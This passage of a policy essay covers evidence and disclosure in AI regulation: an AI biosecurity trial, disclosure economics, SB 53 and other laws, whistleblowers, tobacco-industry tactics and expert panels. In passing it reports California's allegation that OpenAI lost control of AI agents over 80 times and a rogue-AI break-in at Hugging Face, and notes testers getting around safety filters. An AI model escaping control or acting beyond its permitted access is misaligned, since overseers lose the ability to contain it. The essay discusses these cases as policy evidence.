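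Either side could selectively quote accurate figures from this trial. A lobbyist who wants no rules can cite 5.2% against 6.6%. A campaigner who wants strict rules can cite the cell-growing task among people who attended nearly every session, where the AI group did better by a statistically significant margin, 79.7% to 62.5%.

Low success rates make the main result hard to interpret. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but only nine people did in total. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a real one. The result does make a very large effect unlikely for those models and those novices. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, which suggests that they overestimated what the models would add.

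The overestimate looks like an honest mistake, because the researchers published the forecasts alongside the results that contradicted them. The trial's funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Funders who wanted to create alarm would have had a reason to withhold this result.

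The trial also does not show that Anthropic's caution was insincere. The company had said only that it could not rule out a danger, and the trial could not rule out a doubling either. The trial's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case for newer models, which have improved greatly since.

### Who meets the test

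| Part of the test | Playing down harm | Exaggerating danger |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | One mild case: Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI speeds up its research came closer to its warning threshold than the public wording suggested | A rumour about Amodei that would not show disbelief |
| Contrary public statements | a16z and others misdescribed SB 1047, though against a public text | Nobody has documented any |
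| Coordination | Open, through joint letters and campaigns | Open, through joint letters; a secret plan is conjecture |
| Concealed funding | Five researchers left out business interests; some think tanks hide their donors | Nobody has documented any in these cases |

Based on the public record, no AI company meets the whole test. There is more evidence of manufactured doubt than of manufactured alarm, but most of it concerns investors, researchers and think tanks, not developers. The charge of manufactured alarm rests almost entirely on motive, which is a good reason to look for documents but doesn't prove the charge without them.

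If investigators could compare a company's internal risk assessments with what it told legislators the same month, they could settle much of the charge that it manufactures doubt. For the charge of manufacturing alarm, the useful documents would be executives' private estimates of the danger, drafts of the 2023 letters, and any business plan that treats regulation as a way to hold back rivals. Grant agreements and donor lists would show whether hidden money supports either side.

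Some of these documents may not exist. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible flaw can be used against them in a lawsuit. An AI company that follows such advice will leave fewer memos than Brown & Williamson did, whether or not it has anything to hide.

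## Laws and institutions that protect evidence, and their misuse

A company that leaves few incriminating memos still has test results, and a government can order it to publish them. Two economists argued in 1981 that such orders are sometimes unnecessary, because people will infer that a company that stays silent has bad results. The conditions their argument requires rarely hold for AI, and a disclosure law has to supply the missing ones.

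### Why silence should count against a company

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing about the number but may not lie about it, and buyers can count the apples afterwards at no cost. A sensible buyer who hears nothing will assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying so.

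Suppose AI companies' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company knows its own score, and a regulator at first assumes that any silent company has the average score of 50. Every company above 50 gains by publishing its score. The companies still silent now average 25, and once the regulator realises this, those between 25 and 50 publish too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, then to 6.25. After seven rounds, only companies scoring below 1 are still silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

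Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it, provided the buyer can tell when something is missing. He also considered a buyer with time for only a few results. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, so she should assume the others are no better than the worst she has seen. Similarly, an official who receives ten test results and knows the company ran 100 can assume the other 90 are no better than the worst of the ten.

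### Where the argument breaks down

According to teaching notes from Duke University (2025), the result holds only if the manager always has the information, the market knows that he has it, and disclosure costs nothing.

AI companies often fail the first requirement, because nobody may have run the test. Suppose that some companies have no result and officials can't distinguish them from companies that are hiding one. A company with a poor result can then pass for one that never tested. If u is the share of companies without a result, the others will publish only scores above

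cut-off = 100 × √u / (1 + √u)

At that score, a company does equally well by publishing or by letting officials take it for an average silent company.

| Companies with no result | Others hide scores below | Share of all companies hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 9% |
| 10% | 24 | 22% |
| 25% | 33 | 25% |
| 50% | 41 | 21% |

If one company in ten has an honest excuse, more than two in ten can use the same excuse dishonestly. A company may also decide not to test, particularly if a plaintiff could later use a bad result in court. A law that requires every company to run a given test and confirm that it did so therefore achieves a lot, even before anyone checks the scores.

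The second difficulty is verification. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't check. A developer's assurance that it tried hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities is similarly hard to check. For such cases, Grossman suggested relying on guarantees. Buyers can't easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, so they should be suspicious of a seller who won't guarantee it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for a developer to accept liability for specified harms. That could work for frequent, visible failures, but no company could pay for a catastrophe, so its guarantee against one would be worth little.

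Finally, the regulator has to act on her suspicion. If she keeps treating silent companies as average, every company below 50 will stay silent, and she will overrate them by 25 points on average. She may have to do so, since a decision based only on a company's silence would be hard to defend in court. Legislators can solve this by penalizing the silence itself.

Officials should be equally suspicious of a campaign group that announces three alarming test results and won't disclose how many tests it ran.

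### What a false statement costs

Compulsory disclosure is useful only if companies tell the truth. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It also bars developers with annual revenue above $500 million from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026).

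| Law | Forbidden statements | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, since January 2026 | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the company's framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, fines since August 2026 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
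| EU AI Act, other cases | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to public authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) lists the New York penalty amounts. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the European fines for general-purpose models, and Technology's Legal Edge (2025) gives those for other cases. California and New York both cut their penalties while negotiating the laws. California reduced its maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York had planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

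A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A European fine of 3% of revenue would cost it about $600 million. The American penalties also apply only to large developers, although both states forbid smaller ones from misleading people about catastrophic risk.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand documents as the first of the office's three enforcement powers. The European rules punish misleading answers to officials, but a misleading press release would not break that rule. The American laws do cover statements to the public, although a carefully worded half-truth might not break them. Anthropic, for example, would probably have a good-faith defence for its true but incomplete public statement about how much AI was speeding up its research.

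### California's first cases

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the group had misread it.

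Whatever a court might decide, the second accusation is easier to check because OpenAI had made its promise in writing. In May it published a framework that promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such ratings for the three major releases that followed. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had published assessments under an older framework, but that framework does not cover loss of control.

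On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. Its heading cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 so far.

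The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that had not been public. The attorney general had served the company with a subpoena in late September, which the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. The opening of the complaint does not explain what counts as losing control, so some of these cases may have been trivial.

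*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it.

### Why insiders matter

Penalties for lying deter a company only if somebody can discover the lie. In the tobacco cases, insiders often exposed the lies. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied the papers that became public in 1994. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, broke a confidentiality agreement to speak to the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in 1995. CBS feared a lawsuit and did not broadcast the full interview until February 1996. Victor DeNoble, a scientist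 at Philip Morris, had found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company made him withdraw a paper in 1983 and closed his laboratory the next year. He described the work to Congress in 1994, after the company released him from his promise of secrecy.

SB 53 would have protected these men poorly. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Williams worked for an outside firm, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. Wigand spoke to a broadcaster, which the law does not protect. The law also covers only reports about catastrophic risk or breaches of its own rules, so a researcher who found that a chatbot was making users dependent on it would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers employees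 who report illegal conduct.

Within its limits, SB 53 is fairly strong. It bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the employee who made the report every month and inform directors every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The ban on secrecy contracts responds to a real practice, since OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing their shares, until journalists exposed this in 2024.

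The EU's AI Office runs a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects contractors as well and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press.

Insiders can also be mistaken or resentful, and they choose which documents to copy. Investigators therefore need the power to demand the remaining documents.

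### Evidence rules as weapons

Companies have also used rules about what counts as good evidence to attack unwelcome findings. In December 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency completed a report that classed secondhand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. The next year Philip Morris's public relations firm set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which campaigned against supposedly bad science on many subjects so that tobacco would not stand out.

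The company also promoted standards for "good epidemiology", including the idea of disregarding any study in which exposure less than doubled a risk. Weak associations do often turn out to be false, but this standard would have excluded almost all the evidence on passive smoking, because living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly a quarter. It would also have excluded much of the evidence that statins prevent heart attacks, because they lower the risk by about a quarter.

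Congress passed the Information Quality Act of 2000 without hearings, as a short provision in a large spending bill. The act requires federal agencies to ensure the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information they publish, and lets affected people ask for corrections. Jim Tozzi, a former White House budget official whose consulting clients included Philip Morris, played a leading part in drafting it. The tobacco industry had supported his wider efforts to give companies ways to challenge agencies' data.

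In 2002 Tozzi's organisation and a group of corn growers used the act to challenge the EPA over atrazine, a common weedkiller. Some studies had found that it disrupted frogs' hormones. They argued in their petition that the EPA could not rely on such findings until it had an officially validated test for hormone disruption, and the agency agreed in its 2003 assessment. The frog studies were disputed, and the EPA later concluded that atrazine did not affect frogs' sexual development. But the objection would have worked equally well against a correct finding, because it depended on the lack of an official test.

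The Washington Post counted 39 petitions with broad policy stakes in the act's first 20 months, 32 of them from industry. Campaigners for medical marijuana also used the act, filing a petition in 2004 against the government's statement that the drug had no accepted medical use. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a salt industry lawsuit, holding that the act gives nobody a legal right to correct information. Petitions under the act therefore affect agencies mostly by taking up staff time and encouraging caution.

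### The dispute over "gold standard science"

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It requires federal science to meet nine criteria, including reproducibility, transparency, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. The order cites real problems, such as failed replications and agencies' reliance on unlikely worst-case scenarios. It also directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings, which would help outsiders check them.

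Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order. Their main complaint was about enforcement, and few objected to the nine criteria, most of which are ordinary scientific ideals. At each agency, a senior official appointed by its head oversees alleged violations and can have findings corrected and staff referred for discipline. An official who dislikes a result can nearly always find a criterion that it fails, since no study is perfectly reproducible or free of assumptions. Some good evidence also can't meet the criteria in full. For example, long-term studies of air pollution use medical records that researchers promised to keep private.

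The administration itself gave critics an example the day before Trump signed the order, when it published a report on children's health. The news outlet NOTUS soon found that seven of the studies the report cited did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and posted a corrected version.

For AI, the order could matter most to CAISI, the government's testing body. CAISI has to keep many test questions secret and may examine models that no outsider can use, so a developer unhappy with its findings could challenge them as not transparent or reproducible. No such challenge is publicly known.

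### Does the rule apply to both sides?

The Information Quality Act and the 2025 order both govern what the government publishes. A trade association can use the act to demand that an agency correct a warning, but nobody can use it to correct the association's own study unless an agency adopts that study. A fairer rule would require everyone who submits evidence to disclose who paid for it, which assumptions most affect the result and how many other tests the researchers ran.

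A standard of evidence can favour one side even if it is worded the same for everyone, because officials still have to decide what to do when no evidence meets it. If they accept only peer-reviewed, fully reproducible studies, they will have to reject most evidence that advanced AI is dangerous and most evidence that it is safe. Where no regulation exists, companies then remain unregulated. In drug licensing, the same strict standard keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker has proved that it works. Anyone proposing a standard of evidence should therefore have to explain what happens when neither side can meet it.

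SB 53's ban on false statements does better than the Information Quality Act on this test. It covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk in either direction, so a developer that knowingly exaggerated its model's danger would break the law, as would one that concealed it. But the ban applies only to developers, not to campaigners or to the investors and startup groups that misdescribed SB 1047. Extending it to them would run into the constitutional protection of political speech, so a legislature could probably require them, at most, to disclose their funding.

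### Panels that weigh the evidence together

A policymaker who receives ten studies selected from 40 is much less likely to be misled if someone competent has read all 40. Governments have set up expert panels to do this, and the panels protect themselves from interested parties in different ways.

| Panel | Who chooses the experts | Who controls the text | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Its elected scientists, mostly from governments' nominees | Authors write the chapters; governments approve the summary line by line | Major reports every five to seven years |
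| International AI Safety Report | The chair, Yoshua Bengio, selects the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | The writers | Yearly, with shorter updates |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The UN General Assembly appoints 40 people proposed by the secretary-general | The members | Yearly |

The IPCC has the most developed rules on conflicts of interest. It adopted them in 2011, after an error about Himalayan glaciers led to an outside review of its procedures. Authors must declare their interests before they are appointed and update the declaration every year. The rules do not treat a strong opinion as a conflict of interest, and people with strong opinions may serve. The panel tries to balance the views within each team. An author with a conflict may still serve if the panel needs that person's expertise, can manage the conflict and makes it public.

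Members of the UN panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The International AI Safety Report relies more on giving its writers the final say. Companies can comment on drafts, but neither they nor the governments that sponsor the report can veto a sentence. This makes it harder for a government to soften the wording than at the IPCC, where governments approve summaries line by line. However, a government that has accepted every sentence of an IPCC summary finds it awkward to reject the science later. The UN panel has had less political support from the start. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against appointing its members.

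The IPCC's exception for indispensable experts would suit AI, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. The conflict-of-interest form should also ask about grants from foundations that campaign on AI risk. Neither measure addresses funders' earlier decisions, which determined which researchers stayed in the field long enough to become experts.

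All three panels depend mainly on published research, so a company that withholds test results from the public also withholds them from the panels. Legislators could narrow this gap by letting regulators share with the panels what they collect. For instance, companies send California summaries of internal risk, which are exempt from the state's public records law, so a panel would need a confidential way to read them.

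### Keeping an industry away from policy

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, is stricter. Article 5.3 requires countries that have joined to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines adopted in 2008 describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. They advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary, to make those meetings public, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements. They also advise governments to require accurate information from the companies about their products and activities. Countries apply the article and guidelines unevenly, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

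Three differences make it hard to copy Article 5.3 for AI. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, whereas AI has many beneficial uses. AI regulators want safe products more than they want a smaller industry. By the time governments adopted the guidelines, an American court had found that the tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades, and no court has made a comparable finding about the AI industry.

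The most practical difference is that AI companies hold much of the evidence. British and American government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters under voluntary arrangements that a strict version of Article 5.3 would have ruled out. Without that testing, the filters would have been weaker. Such a rule would also make the White House Accord on Super Intelligence impossible, including its pledge to hire outside auditors.

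Part of Article 5.3 would still be useful. Its guidelines treat a company's duty to supply information separately from its opportunity to shape decisions, and an AI regulator could do the same. Companies would have to provide test results, incident logs and access to models, and their engineers would have to answer questions about them. Officials would publish a record of every meeting with a company and would not let it draft the rules or choose the thresholds. The EU partly did this with its code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote the text, while companies and many other groups commented on drafts. Campaigners complained that the companies got better access than everyone else, and a public record of the meetings would have let others judge whether this was true.
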